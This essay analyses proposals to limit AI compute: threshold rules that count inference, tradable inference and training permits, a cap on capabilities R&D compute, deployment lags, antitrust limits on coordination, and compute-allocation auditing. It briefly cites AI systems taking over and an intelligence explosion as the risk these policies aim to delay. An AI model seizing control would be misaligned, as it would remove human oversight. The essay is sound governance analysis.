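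*The Inference Gap* calls keeping training compute below a legal threshold and making up the difference with inference compute "threshold decoupling". Pistillo and Villalobos propose to close this loophole by converting unusually high inference compute into an equivalent amount of training compute. In their example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would normally use about 10¹¹ FLOP per request. If its developer used 10¹⁵ instead, the regulator would multiply the training figure by 100 and treat the model as if it had been trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, well above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

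In this example, much depends on how normal use is defined. Pistillo and Villalobos call the step from 10¹¹ to 10¹⁵ three orders of magnitude, but it is four. 10¹¹ FLOP looks like the compute needed for one token, since a model with 50 billion parameters uses that much to produce one, at two operations per parameter. A 10,000-token answer from that model would take 10¹⁵ FLOP. Reasoning models can easily write that much about a hard problem, so the rule could push a model over the threshold because it worked as its developer intended.

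Pistillo and Villalobos themselves raise two practical objections. Developers may not use the loophole, because it makes every answer more expensive. And in mathematics and coding, where inference can replace so much training, a regulator would have to watch models trained with as little as 10²² FLOP. Hundreds of models had already been trained with more than 10²³ FLOP when they wrote.

Falling prices weaken the cost objection over time. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a standard set of tests fell by a median factor of 73 per year. The figure is very uncertain, since a different way of averaging gave a factor of 32,000, and leaving out one group of results reduced that to 27. The monitoring problem is harder to solve, especially for models that anyone can download, where users decide how much inference to run and the developer may never find out.

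Ord suggests a simpler rule with two thresholds. A law would cover any model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training, and also models above a lower figure, such as 10²⁴, if the developer had trained them further to use large amounts of inference compute. The regulator would not need to meter queries. But Ord concedes that this rule would be more complicated than a single threshold and would lose some of the clarity that makes thresholds useful. Since most leading models are now reasoning models, the lower figure would become the effective threshold for much of the industry.

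Ord also suggests testing what models can do with a large inference budget. The code of practice for the EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most advanced models to take inference into account, and the Act lets officials classify a model by its abilities, which Ord says California's SB 53 does not allow. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results across a wide range of budgets, because a single score may not show what a model would do with more compute.

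Before issuing credit for a training cut, the authority could run the smaller model with several hundred times its usual inference compute and compare it with the company's previous model. If the two performed equally well on dangerous tasks, the authority could refuse the credit. This test could at least catch the worst cases, but if the smaller model's score was still rising when the test ended, it would be only a lower bound on what the model could do.

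## Two proposals for tradable compute permits

An authority that issues offset credits must guess what each company would otherwise have trained, whatever test it applies first. Allowance trading avoids that guess, and two proposals from 2026 apply it to different kinds of compute. Marco Bornstein and Amrit Singh Bedi would limit inference but not training, while Joel Christoph, an economist and fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, would limit large training runs but not inference. Training and inference can partly replace each other, so companies could get around either plan by shifting compute to the kind it doesn't limit. As written, neither plan fixes the total amount of compute even for the kind it covers.

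### A limit on inference

Bornstein and Bedi want AI to use less electricity, and they want small companies and universities to have a better chance against the largest developers. Each year, a government would give "AI Allowances" to every company that performs more than a set number of operations. The allowances would permit a certain amount of power for running models. A company could use them, sell them or bank them for a later year. A company that used more power than its allowances permitted would pay a heavy penalty.

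They leave out training because they fear that a cap on all compute would be "harsh, unrealistic, and detrimental to state-of-the-art research". They also cite research that inference causes an outsized share of emissions, and inference earns AI companies most of their money. The limit covers only inference "for consumer use", so a company could run any number of AI agents on its own research without an allowance. This would raise the cost of serving customers but not of building the next model, the reverse of what Larsen and Dean want from reallocation.

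### How many allowances each company gets

Carbon markets commonly use two formulas to give out free allowances. Under grandfathering, a company's allowances depend on its past use:

A = γ × H

A is the number of allowances, H is the company's use in an earlier period, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the allocation over time. If a company used 100 units and γ is 0.9, it gets 90. This does fix the total, at 90% of what all the companies used before. But the most wasteful companies get the most allowances and a new company gets none. Bornstein and Bedi therefore prefer benchmarking:

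A = O × B × C

O is the company's output, B is the benchmark and C is an "assistance factor". For a steelmaker, O would be tonnes of steel and B the carbon dioxide that an efficient plant emits per tonne. In the AI version, O is the number of operations the company performs and B is the energy an efficient company needs for each one. The proposal's unit for B is "watts per FLOP", but a watt is a rate of energy use, so the allowances have to stand for energy. C is normally 1. The authority can raise it for a company that uses hydropower or might move abroad, and lower it for one that burns fossil fuels, breaks the rules or abuses a monopoly.

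If the company itself uses E units of energy per operation, its allowances cover this many operations:

F = A ÷ E = O × C × (B ÷ E)

A company at the benchmark, with C equal to 1, may therefore perform O operations, the number it already performs. Bornstein and Bedi describe benchmarking as letting each company keep its current output, whatever the others do. Such a rule limits the energy per operation but not the total. If the industry's inference doubles from 100 units to 200 while the authority tightens the benchmark by 10%, total allowances rise by 80%.

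The authority could instead base O on past output. Bornstein and Bedi mention that the EU's carbon market uses a two-year average. But if the industry ran 50 units of inference two years ago and 100 last year, O would be 75, and companies at the benchmark would have to run a quarter less than last year. That would limit the total, but it would force companies to turn customers away, which Bornstein and Bedi want to avoid. It would be better to set the total first and then scale down every company's allocation by the same fraction to fit it. A growing company's extra allowances would then come out of the other companies' allocations.

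They also expect the benchmark to fall as companies become more efficient, and say that this will reduce the number of operations. But if B and E fall by the same proportion, say 30%, their ratio stays the same, and so does F.

Measuring output in operations causes another problem, because AI customers want answers, whereas steel customers want the steel itself. Bornstein and Bedi's main example of efficiency is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that got similar results with much less computing. Suppose a company halves the operations it needs for each answer. It has spare allowances to sell at first, but once O reflects its lower use, its allocation halves and the surplus disappears. A company that installs more efficient chips keeps its surplus until the benchmark reflects the improvement. The authority could count answers or tokens instead, but companies would then have a reason to produce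 many short answers or text that takes little computing.

### A trade between two companies

Suppose two companies each ran 100 units of inference last year. The benchmark is 1 gigawatt-hour (GWh) per unit and C is 1, so each gets 100 allowances of 1 GWh.

| | Efficient company | Inefficient company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per unit of compute | 0.8 GWh | 1.25 GWh | |
| Energy needed to repeat last year | 80 GWh | 125 GWh | 205 GWh |
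| Allowances received | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Allowances after the sale of 20 | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Compute after the sale | 100 units | 96 units | 196 units |

If each unit of compute earns the inefficient company $1 million, an allowance is worth up to $800,000 to it. At $500,000 each, it pays $10 million for the 20 allowances and earns $16 million from the 16 extra units. The efficient company receives $10 million for allowances it didn't need. Compared with last year, energy use falls by 5 GWh and compute by 4 units.

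If the efficient company finds more customers, it might instead keep its allowances and run 125 units while the other company runs only 80. Together they would run 205 units, more than before the scheme, on the same 200 GWh. A fixed number of energy allowances limits electricity use, but the amount of compute depends on which companies use them.

Bornstein and Bedi hope that small, efficient companies will be the sellers. But a university lab or start-up that is too small for the scheme gets no allowances to sell. The largest companies may also be the most efficient, since they can afford the newest chips. Bornstein and Bedi report that Google has cut its emissions per prompt by a factor of more than 30. Small companies could easily end up buying allowances from large ones.

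### Why the best level of use falls

Bornstein and Bedi also offer a proof that a company will use less compute under their scheme. They start with a company that has no allowances to worry about and chooses x, its operations in a year, to make this as large as possible:

u = −x^(−k) − a × x

The first term is the model's error, which shrinks as the company uses more operations, and k controls how quickly. The second is the running cost, at a per operation. The company should keep adding operations until the last one improves the model by exactly what it costs to run:

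x* = (k ÷ a)^(1 ÷ (k + 1))

Under the scheme, each operation also uses up an allowance that the company could have sold at a price b. The full cost of an operation is therefore a + b, even if the company got the allowance for free:

x* = (k ÷ (a + b))^(1 ÷ (k + 1))

Since b is positive, x* is lower than before. If k is 1 and both a and b are 0.01, use falls by 29%, from 10 operations to 7.07. A company with free allowances for 10 operations could sell the other 2.93 and end up better off than without the scheme. It would break even with free allowances for about 8.3.

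The argument about free allowances is sound, but the result depends on someone being willing to buy at price b. If every company is like this one and has allowances for 10 operations, all want to sell and none want to buy, so the price drops to zero and each company goes back to 10 operations. To reduce average use to 8, the authority would have to issue allowances for only 8 operations per company, and the price would settle at about 0.0056. The reduction comes from issuing fewer allowances, so a scheme that issues more allowances as output grows may produce little or no reduction.

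The proof also covers only one year and treats F as fixed. Under the benchmark formula, a company that uses more this year gets more allowances later. If O is the average of the previous two years, a company at the benchmark gets back half an allowance in each of the next two years for every one it uses now. At a steady price and 5% interest, those later allowances are worth 93% of the one it used. The net cost of using an allowance is then 7% of b, so use falls by about 3% instead of 29%.

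The error term is also questionable. It is based on evidence that bigger models trained on more data make fewer mistakes, but a chatbot that gains a million users needs much more inference without giving better answers. The formula omits the revenue from those users, which is the main reason companies buy inference compute.

### Where the compute could go

The scheme adds b to the cost of each inference operation but not to the cost of training. A company that owns its chips can use the chip time it saves on inference to train models. The proof would still show a fall in compute because it has no variable for training.

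Overtraining would be another way to save allowances. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that a developer can cut inference compute to a fifth by using 16 times the training compute. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP and uses 10²⁷ for inference over the model's one-year life. Overtraining would save 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP of inference but add 1.5 × 10²⁷ of training, so it normally wouldn't pay. But if the allowance for an inference operation costs as much as running it, each operation saved is worth twice as much, and overtraining becomes slightly cheaper than not overtraining. Total compute then rises by 64%, from 1.1 × 10²⁷ to 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, while inference, which is all the scheme counts, falls by 80%.

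No one has tried the scheme, so there is no evidence of how much compute would move to training. But companies would clearly have an incentive to move it there, and the extra electricity would undo part of the saving that Bornstein and Bedi want. One of the alternatives they list might work better. A company would pay a deposit based on the energy it plans to use for training, and would get part of it back if it trained the model efficiently or if the finished model ran efficiently. They mention this only briefly, but it would at least put a price on training.

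### Permits weighted by risk

Christoph wrote the World Economic Forum's proposal for a cap on the compute used in high-stakes training runs. The regulator would decide which runs count, using compute thresholds and signs of a model's capability, and would issue the permits at least partly by auction. Independent evaluators assess each developer, and their findings determine a risk multiplier, m:

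permits needed = m × compute used

A developer with strong safeguards and a low risk of misuse gets a low multiplier and needs fewer permits. Joel Christoph's World Economic Forum author page lists tradable compute permits as part of his research, but he does not seem to have published a longer version of the proposal with worked-out rules or numbers. The multipliers here are only examples.

At a multiplier of 0.8, 100 permits cover 125 units of compute, and at 1.5 they cover about 67. A cap of 1,000 permits could therefore allow anything from 667 to 1,250 units. Trading pushes the total up because permits are worth more to developers with lower multipliers. If each unit of compute is worth $1 million to both developers, a permit is worth $1.25 million to a developer with a multiplier of 0.8 and about $670,000 to a riskier one with a multiplier of 1.5. When the riskier developer sells 30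 permits to the other, it gives up 20 units of compute and the buyer gains 37.5.

Christoph could reply that the cap is meant to limit risk. He compares it to bank capital rules, which require banks to hold more capital against risky loans than safe ones. A bank can lend twice as much on the same capital if its loans carry half the risk weight. Similarly, his permits would hold total risk steady if every multiplier were right and risk rose in proportion to compute.

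That second condition is doubtful, because a model might become dangerous suddenly once it has a particular ability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute "a very imperfect proxy" for a model's risk, a less direct one than the model's capabilities, and advises against basing high-stakes decisions directly on compute thresholds. And if the aim is to give society more time to prepare, even a careful developer uses up some of that time by training with 25% more compute.

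A simple fix would be to set a minimum multiplier of 1. Compute could then never exceed the number of permits, and developers with high multipliers would still have a reason to improve. But a developer already at 1 would gain nothing from becoming safer.

### Who bears the errors

The multiplier combines how dangerous a model is with how well its developer controls it. The two can move in opposite directions, and a very capable model with excellent safeguards may still be more dangerous than a weak one with none. Safeguards on a company's public service do nothing once someone steals the model and runs it elsewhere.

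Like capability-adjusted units, multipliers have a timing problem, because a developer needs its permits before there is a model to test. The evaluators could base the multiplier on the developer's previous model and its general practices. If they waited to test the new model, a developer that expected a multiplier of 0.8 might buy 80 permits for a run of 100 units, then learn from the tests that it needed 150. The regulator could instead require 150 permits at the start and return the extra 70 if the model did well. This is safer for the public, but it ties up scarce permits for months.

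Suppose a developer should get a multiplier of 1.2 but gets 0.8. With 100 permits it can use 125 units of compute instead of 83, and the public bears the added risk. If the evaluators make the opposite mistake, the developer loses 42 units. It will certainly appeal against a multiplier that is too high, but it has no reason to report one that is too low. The errors that go uncorrected will therefore tend to favour developers.

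Good evaluators could reduce these errors, but they need a lot of access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which deals with models whose developers keep the parameters private, describes audits based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance*, says there are too few qualified evaluators and their methods are not yet comparable between countries. He suggests a standard report format that still lets evaluators use different methods. This would help a regulator judge a single report, but a multiplier also requires those methods to give consistent answers, because the result determines how much compute a company gets.

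AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests using capability measurements more broadly. A government would measure the abilities of frontier models, partly with private tests that are harder to game, and adjust its rules on how companies divide their compute. If every company faces the same adjustment, each gains less from scoring low, but also less from improving its safeguards, which Christoph wants to reward.

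### Random audits and rising fines

Christoph proposes that regulators audit developers at random instead of monitoring every training run in real time. Penalties would rise for repeat offenders, so that complying costs less than cheating. If a hidden run saves a developer $100 million in permits and an audit has a 10% chance of exposing it, the fine has to exceed $1 billion to deter the developer.

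Rising penalties work best when there are many small offences. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. A low first fine might therefore apply to the run that mattered most. With so few runs, the regulator could audit every declared run and save random checks for data centres where a developer might be hiding something.

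Christoph argues that compute is easy to audit because cloud providers already record and bill it by the hour. Those records show how long the chips ran, but not necessarily what they were used for. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, AI companies don't yet keep the accounts needed to audit their compute use. Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research compute went to safety came from best-effort labels covering one week.

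### A market with few traders

In a carbon market, a steelworks can buy permits from a power station that doesn't compete with it, but an AI developer would often have to buy from a direct rival. Suppose a company has ten spare permits and a rival offers $2 million for each. Selling them would bring in $20 million, but if the rival's new model would then reduce the seller's profits by $50 million, the company will keep them. If it can bank permits, it can also use them later.

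Bornstein and Bedi call the market for frontier AI an oligopoly, a market dominated by a few companies, but in their proof companies trade at a price that none of them can influence. Their assistance factor would let an authority cut the allocation of a company that abused its position, but only after the abuse was established, and only in a later year. Christoph expects trading to send compute to its "highest-value uses". But an auction can only show who is willing to pay the most, and a leading developer might pay a lot just to keep permits away from its rivals. I think either scheme would need a limit on how many permits one company can hold.

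Banking is also riskier here than in a carbon market, where it matters little whether a factory emits a tonne of carbon dioxide this year or in three years. A developer that saves ten permits a year for three years can put 30 extra units of compute into one model. Like saved offset credits, those permits would also yield more capability as algorithms improved. Permits that expired after a year would prevent this, but banking also steadies prices, because companies can save permits when they are cheap and use them when they are expensive.

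Prices could swing sharply without it. Christoph recalls that the EU's carbon market issued too many permits at first and prices crashed. Regulators later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have fallen by about 47%. A compute regulator would have much less time to correct a mistake. If demand doubles every six months, as *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes for total compute, a cap set 20% too high would start to limit companies' use after about seven weeks. A year after that, companies would want four times as much compute as the permits allowed. The regulator could sell extra permits whenever the price reached a set maximum, but that would raise the cap. Bornstein and Bedi's benchmark would soften the swings in much the same way, because the number of allowances increases as use grows.

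### Split runs and moves abroad

Christoph acknowledges that developers might divide their work to stay below the threshold for high-stakes runs. If the threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP, a company could train four specialised models with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP each and combine them into one product, using 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total without a permit. Including signs of capability in the definition of a high-stakes run might cover the combined system, but only after training was over.

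Carnegie Endowment (2025) criticises rules that target individual models, partly because powerful AI systems now combine several models with other software. A permit scheme could count all of a company's training over a year and exempt the first 10²⁶ FLOP so that small developers don't need permits. The regulator would have to add up the compute of companies with the same owner, because otherwise a developer could claim the exemption repeatedly through subsidiaries. Bornstein and Bedi's scheme has the same weakness, because it also covers only companies above a certain size.

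The proposals would give out free allowances to discourage companies from moving abroad. This makes it cheaper to stay, but a company can still profit by moving some of its work. Suppose it has 100 free allowances and moves 30 allowances' worth of inference to a data centre in a country without the scheme. Until its allocation is reduced to match, it can sell the 30 allowances it no longer needs. Counting all inference for domestic customers, wherever the chips are, would close this loophole but would be harder to check.

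Auctions give companies a stronger reason to leave, since they have to pay for every permit. Training is also easier to move than inference, because no customers are waiting for a quick reply. Christoph would spend some of the auction revenue on audit capacity in poorer countries, and countries in the scheme would accept each other's audits. Both measures give governments a reason to join, but a developer could still train in a country that stays out. Accepting each other's audits could also create problems among members as long as evaluation methods differ. If a domestic evaluator gives a developer a multiplier of 1.2 and a foreign one gives it 0.8, the developer can get 50% more compute from the same permits by choosing the foreign evaluator.

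## Cutting research compute while serving more customers

Larsen and Dean would limit the share of compute that a company spends on capabilities R&D and let it use the rest to serve customers, run safeguards or do safety research. Because the company would be moving its own chips from one use to another, it wouldn't have to buy permits from a rival. It also wouldn't have to persuade an authority that it would otherwise have trained more, because an auditor would check how it had divided its compute over, for example, the past two weeks. The proposal is weak in two places: the company's total compute can grow fast enough to cancel the cut, and the limit depends on how capabilities R&D is defined.

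### The shares before and after

Larsen and Dean illustrate the change with an imaginary company:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | about 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers (programs that watch for misuse) | 4% | 11% |
| Other R&D, such as safety research | 4% | 11% |
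| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Idle compute includes new racks that the company hasn't started to use and spare chips that it keeps in case others break down. Capabilities R&D includes a lot of inference as well as training, because a company runs its own models to write research code and generate attempts for reinforcement learning.

The second row is what Larsen and Dean call the "trained on" part of customer use, meaning conversations that the company later trains a model on, directly or in paraphrase. They count this part as capabilities compute too, so the capabilities total falls from 66% to 20%. (The shares add up to 100% only if the "trained on" part comes on top of the 19%.)

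To reach 20%, the company would have to cut the fraction of customer compute that feeds back into training from about a tenth to about a fiftieth. If the fraction stayed at a tenth while customer use grew to 52% of the total, the "trained on" part would be 5% and the capabilities total would be 24%. Even at a fiftieth, the count may understate the benefit of that training, since a model might learn more from a customer's real problems and corrections than from the same amount of compute spent on invented exercises.

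Capabilities work loses 46 percentage points and the other uses gain 46, so the changes offset one to one in chip time. They may not offset one to one in danger, because the company could use part of its larger customer share to run its existing model for longer on each question, which on some tasks has the same effect as more training.

### A share of a growing total

The limit applies to a share, so the amount of research compute can still rise. Suppose the company starts with 100 units and its total grows 2.5 times a year. Its capabilities compute falls from 66 units to 20, a factor of 3.3, and returns to 66 after:

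log 3.3 ÷ log 2.5 ≈ 1.3 years

| Years after the cut | Total compute | Capabilities compute with no limit | With a 20% limit | With a limit of 20 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 66 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 250 | 165 | 50 | 20 |
| 1.3 | 330 | 218 | 66 | 20 |
| 2 | 625 | 413 | 125 | 20 |
| 3 | 1,563 | 1,031 | 313 | 20 |

If total compute grew fourfold a year, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2024 and 2025, research compute would return to its old level in about ten months. The company would always have 70% less research compute than it would have had without the 20% limit, but the limit would slow the growth of research compute only once, at the start.

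A share limit also gives companies a reason to make their total compute look large. At 20%, every four units of other compute allow one more unit of capabilities compute. A company could keep old chips idle or on undemanding work and do more research on its new ones. The limit would also favour companies with other large businesses. If a developer with 100 units merged with a cloud provider that had 300 and counted all 400, its research limit would rise from 20 units to 80. The auditor would need a firm rule about which compute counts towards the total.

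An absolute limit avoids these problems. *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends a hard cap on the total compute that AI companies use for internal R&D, to slow the improvement of algorithms. It recommends this over taxes on tokens, bans on new data centres and six-month pauses in training, which it argues would probably all have significant downsides.

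However, someone would have to choose the number. Setting the same number for every company would let small developers grow but force the largest to cut deeply, while basing it on past use would favour the heaviest users, as grandfathering does. Errors in converting chips to H100-equivalents would also matter more. If a company uses the same mix of chips for research and for customers, a wrong rating changes both parts of a share by the same proportion and leaves the share unchanged, but it does change an absolute total.

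A fixed number also gets much stricter over time. After three years, 20 units would be just over 1% of the company's compute, and the pressure to raise the limit would be intense. A published schedule that raised the limit by, say, 50% a year might last longer and would still be far tighter than a fixed share.

### The estimate of a one-year delay

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027, tighter than the 20% in their example, would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. They mean a period in which AI systems do so much AI research that progress speeds itself up.

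A simple calculation, separate from their own model, shows how this result depends on timing and growth. It assumes, as *Agreements Have a Clock* does, that the pace of progress varies with the square root of research compute. Cutting the share from 66% to 15% then divides the pace by about 2.1. If total compute grows 2.5 times a year, the pace rises by a factor of 1.58 each year with or without the cap. Let T be the years until the explosion without the cap and D the delay. The company has to make the same total progress either way, so:

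1.58^(T + D) − 1 = 2.1 × (1.58^T − 1)

| Explosion without the cap | Delay |
|---|---|
| January 2028 | 9 months |
| Late summer 2028 | 12 months |
| January 2030 | 16 months |
| Any later date | never more than 19 months |

Starting the cap earlier can't extend the delay beyond 19 months, because total compute grows 4.4 times in that time, which brings research compute back to its old level. If total compute grew fourfold a year, the maximum delay would be about 13 months. A limit fixed at 15 units would delay an explosion expected in late summer 2028 by about three and a half years.

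The delay depends less on the square-root assumption than one might expect. For the same date, it would be about nine months if the pace varied with the cube root of compute and 17 months if it varied in direct proportion. These figures assume that every leading developer obeys the cap and that the companies would otherwise have kept spending 66% of their compute on capabilities.

A year is therefore a plausible estimate, though it could easily be off by several months. Larsen and Dean published quickly because they consider the situation urgent, and say they are "not very confident in any given detail". They think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI systems from taking over, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable. Their two candidates are Plan A, the AI Futures Project's plan for international pacing, and Plan S, an international agreement drafted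 by the research institute MIRI.

### What counts as capabilities research

A cap that covered only large training runs would be easier to define, but Lifland argues that it would create a "software overhang", because researchers would keep finding better algorithms while the runs were paused. The company could use all those improvements at once when training resumed, and other countries could steal them in the meantime. Larsen and Dean's cap therefore also covers experiments, producing and filtering data, and any internal use of models that supports this work.

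They count anything that improves capabilities at all, even if it also makes models safer. Many kinds of work do both:

- Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer, but also makes it better at long jobs.
- Testing a model for dangerous hacking skills doesn't change the model, but a list of the tasks it failed tells researchers what to train next.
- A classifier that blocks misuse could also pick out good examples for training.
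- Making a model cheaper to run lets a company serve more customers with the same chips, but also lets it generate more attempts for reinforcement learning.

A strict reading would put most of this work under the cap. A safety team whose method also improved the model would have to compete with the capabilities teams for the same 20%, and its managers might prefer a less useful project that clearly fell outside the cap. Safety research on the newest models would suffer most, since testing a method that needs a large training run could also produce a more capable model.

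A looser reading would let a company hide capabilities work in the "other R&D" category, which holds 11% of its compute in the example. If all of that went to capabilities, capabilities work would actually use 31% of the company's compute. Under the square-root assumption, research would then run at 69% of its original pace instead of 55%, so the cap would be considerably weaker but would still slow research.

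Larsen and Dean concede that they have no crisp definition, but say the exact line matters little as long as a company can't get large capability gains from compute on the other side of it. This is a sensible aim, but whoever classifies a project must do so when the project runs, and its value for capabilities may become clear only months later.

The AI Futures Project had tried to avoid drawing the line in *How to pace the US frontier*, its August 2026 proposal. A company would have to spend minimum shares of its compute on outside customers and on "transparent" safety work, for example 70% and 25%. It would publish all the code and results from the transparent part, with limited exceptions. It could still cheat by doing capabilities research there, but it would gain little because its rivals would get the results too.

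Those two minimums leave 5% for everything else, including all secret research. That is much stricter than the November example, and a company with 7% of its chips idle could comply only if the rules excluded idle chips from the total. Publication also has a drawback, because if safety work produced a better training method, every developer could use it.

### Customers' money and customers' research

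Companies would probably find customers for the freed compute easily. According to Mint's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says company is giving up short-term cloud revenue*, Google turns away cloud business to keep enough compute for its own AI researchers. Shifting compute from research to customers would reverse that choice and should bring in money in the short run.

In Larsen and Dean's example, customer compute grows to about two and a half times its original level. If the price per unit halved, revenue would still rise by about a quarter, and the company could spend the extra money on chips. Suppose this raised the growth of its total compute from 2.5 to 3 times a year. Under the 20% limit, research compute would return to its old level in 1.1 years instead of 1.3.

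The extra money can't buy much compute at first. Pichai told his interviewer that Google's present capacity reflects decisions he made in 2024, and that it would be "incredibly difficult" to accommodate a new commercial customer in 2027. In the longer run, the company could end up with more compute or less. Investors pay for data centres partly because they expect better models, and a company that paced alone might lose its investors and customers to rivals. Under an absolute limit, extra revenue could still buy more chips, but the company couldn't use them for more capabilities research.

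Some customers also do AI research. Lifland worries that a company could have its own publicly available model, or another company's, do research for it and then bring the results in-house. Suppose two developers each have 100 units of compute and a 20% cap on capabilities compute, and each sells the other 15 units of inference for research. Both report 20 units of capabilities compute and 15 units of ordinary customer use, but each uses 35 units to develop its next model. The "trained on" category doesn't cover this, because the seller never trains on the conversations.

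A rule requiring buyers to count purchased inference as their own capabilities compute would correct the compute accounting for companies under the cap, but it wouldn't cover start-ups, universities and foreign developers. They would benefit from the cheaper and more plentiful inference the policy creates, though they would still need their own chips for experiments and training.

### The Institute for Progress: cut only above a threshold

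Lifland distinguishes unconditional pacing, such as a 10% cap on AI research compute that stays in force throughout, from pacing that starts only when a condition is met. The Institute for Progress (IFP) prefers conditional pacing. Its August 2026 report responds to a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop the tools to pace automated AI research.

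Under IFP's plan, experts would first identify which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move staff and compute into inference and new applications, or into making further automation safer, including by strengthening society's defences against attacks.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would write guidelines in advance on the thresholds, how to divide resources between capability research and safety techniques, and how to keep companies commercially viable during a reallocation. IFP gives no percentages and doesn't think the present level of automation justifies a cut. It thinks that even with pacing, the industry might improve its models much faster than companies do today.

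IFP disagrees with Larsen and Dean mainly about the value of waiting. It points out that, as of August 2026, Epoch AI's benchmarking showed no recent speed-up in AI progress. If automated research never causes a speed-up, an unconditional cap would sacrifice useful research without any benefit. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues, who wrote the IFP report, say they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides.

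But IFP also cautions that progress could accelerate quickly and with little warning. A threshold has to leave time to measure the danger, agree that a company has crossed the line and move the compute. If the pace of progress were already doubling every few months, a six-month delay in responding could eliminate most of the benefit. A modest cap in advance, with a deeper cut once a company crossed a threshold, would reduce that risk and be less burdensome than Larsen and Dean's proposal.

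They also disagree about disclosure. IFP wants companies to publish how they divide their compute but opposes requiring it by law. Larsen and Dean would put the figures in the safety framework that companies publish under California's SB 53, and later in financial reports or another channel with real penalties for false statements.

### Waiting periods as an alternative

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, has argued for restricting the use of new models inside AI companies instead of reallocating compute. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), a reply by Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, compares the two approaches. Under a six-month "deployment lag", a company could do AI research only with models that are at least six months old, or that are no more capable than those it had six months earlier. A "freeze" would ban AI research with any model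 above a fixed level of capability.

According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic has adopted a 14-day lag before a newly trained model that advances the frontier can be used for research on future models. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wants Congress to require a lag of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Anthropic's rule exempts safety work, so the company still has to decide which projects count as safety.

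The faster AI improves, the more a lag slows research. If better models double the speed of research once a year, working with models that are 90 days old makes research about 16% slower, while a 14-day lag makes it only about 3% slower. If they double it every two months, the 90-day lag makes research almost two thirds slower. By comparison, cutting compute from 66% to 20% immediately slows research by about 45% under the square-root assumption.

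elifland and romeo judge caps to be about as good as lags or slightly better, but say they could easily change their minds. Leaving politics aside, they would combine the two, using the cap for an immediate slowdown and the lag for its longer-term benefits. If one were much easier to enact, they would support that one.

Critics of Amodei's plan have raised an objection that also applies to caps. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who fears that regulating frontier companies would let incumbents write the rules and shut out newcomers. He also asks who would control the regulator. A cap that exempted small developers would address the first concern but not the second.

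ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* is more favourable to limits on compute. It predicts that they would shrink the United States' lead over China but probably not eliminate it. One reason is that each step up in capability takes several times as much compute, so a company that gives up a large share of its compute falls back less than one might expect. This also weakens the case for the cap as a safety measure, because society gains little time from a cut that sets a developer back only slightly.

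### Agreements between rivals

A company that cuts its research alone risks losing customers to rivals, so each company would like the others to cut at the same time. In the United States, agreeing to do so could be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight explains that a court could treat an agreement to slow AI development as a restriction of output.

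The outcome would depend largely on which of two tests the court applied. Some agreements, such as those that fix prices or simply restrict output, are illegal "per se", which means the court doesn't consider whether they did any good. Holland & Knight doubts that any safety argument would save an agreement in that category. Under the other test, the "rule of reason", a court weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

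Reallocation might do better than a plain slowdown under the second test, because customers would get more of the existing service. But a court could still object that the companies had agreed to improve their products more slowly. Holland & Knight says a promise to slow down together looks very different from a joint investment in safety research in which each company still sets its own timetable. Existing exemptions, including the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, give only partial protection. Amodei has written that some coordination would need "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions".

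Larsen and Dean's disclosures could let companies act without an agreement. One company could cut its share and publish the audited figures, and others could then decide whether to follow, in what Larsen and Dean call a "race to the top". The legal risk would rise if companies discussed their cuts privately first, or if each promised to cut only on condition that the others did. But a company afraid of losing customers would want assurance that the others would cut too. A law that imposed the same cap on every large developer would provide that assurance without an agreement between rivals.

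## Checking that a reduction happened

A company's rivals have little reason to believe it has cut its research compute unless an outsider can check. The most detailed plan for checking is verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD), in which a company regularly reports how it divides its compute among uses and an independent auditor tests the report. Larsen and Dean designed VCAD to support their reallocation plan. VCAD could probably confirm a large cut. It suits offset credits much less well, because a credit depends on the difference between two audited figures, and that difference can be smaller than the errors in them.

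### From a job log to a published share

The process starts with a database of every job that runs on the company's chips. Each entry gives the type of chip, the time, the number of chip-hours and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, the company also records the code and datasets. For inference, it also records the model, the number of tokens, whether the conversation is used for training and, in most cases, the transcript.

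Jobs can start other jobs, especially when AI agents run experiments, so the log links each research job to the agent that started it and to any jobs it started. An auditor could follow these links to see whether a project labelled as safety research led to a large training run. An auditor could also cross-check entries against each other. In the example on Larsen and Dean's website, a misuse monitor processed 41 million tokens, the same number as one customer's job, as one would expect if the monitor read all of that customer's traffic.

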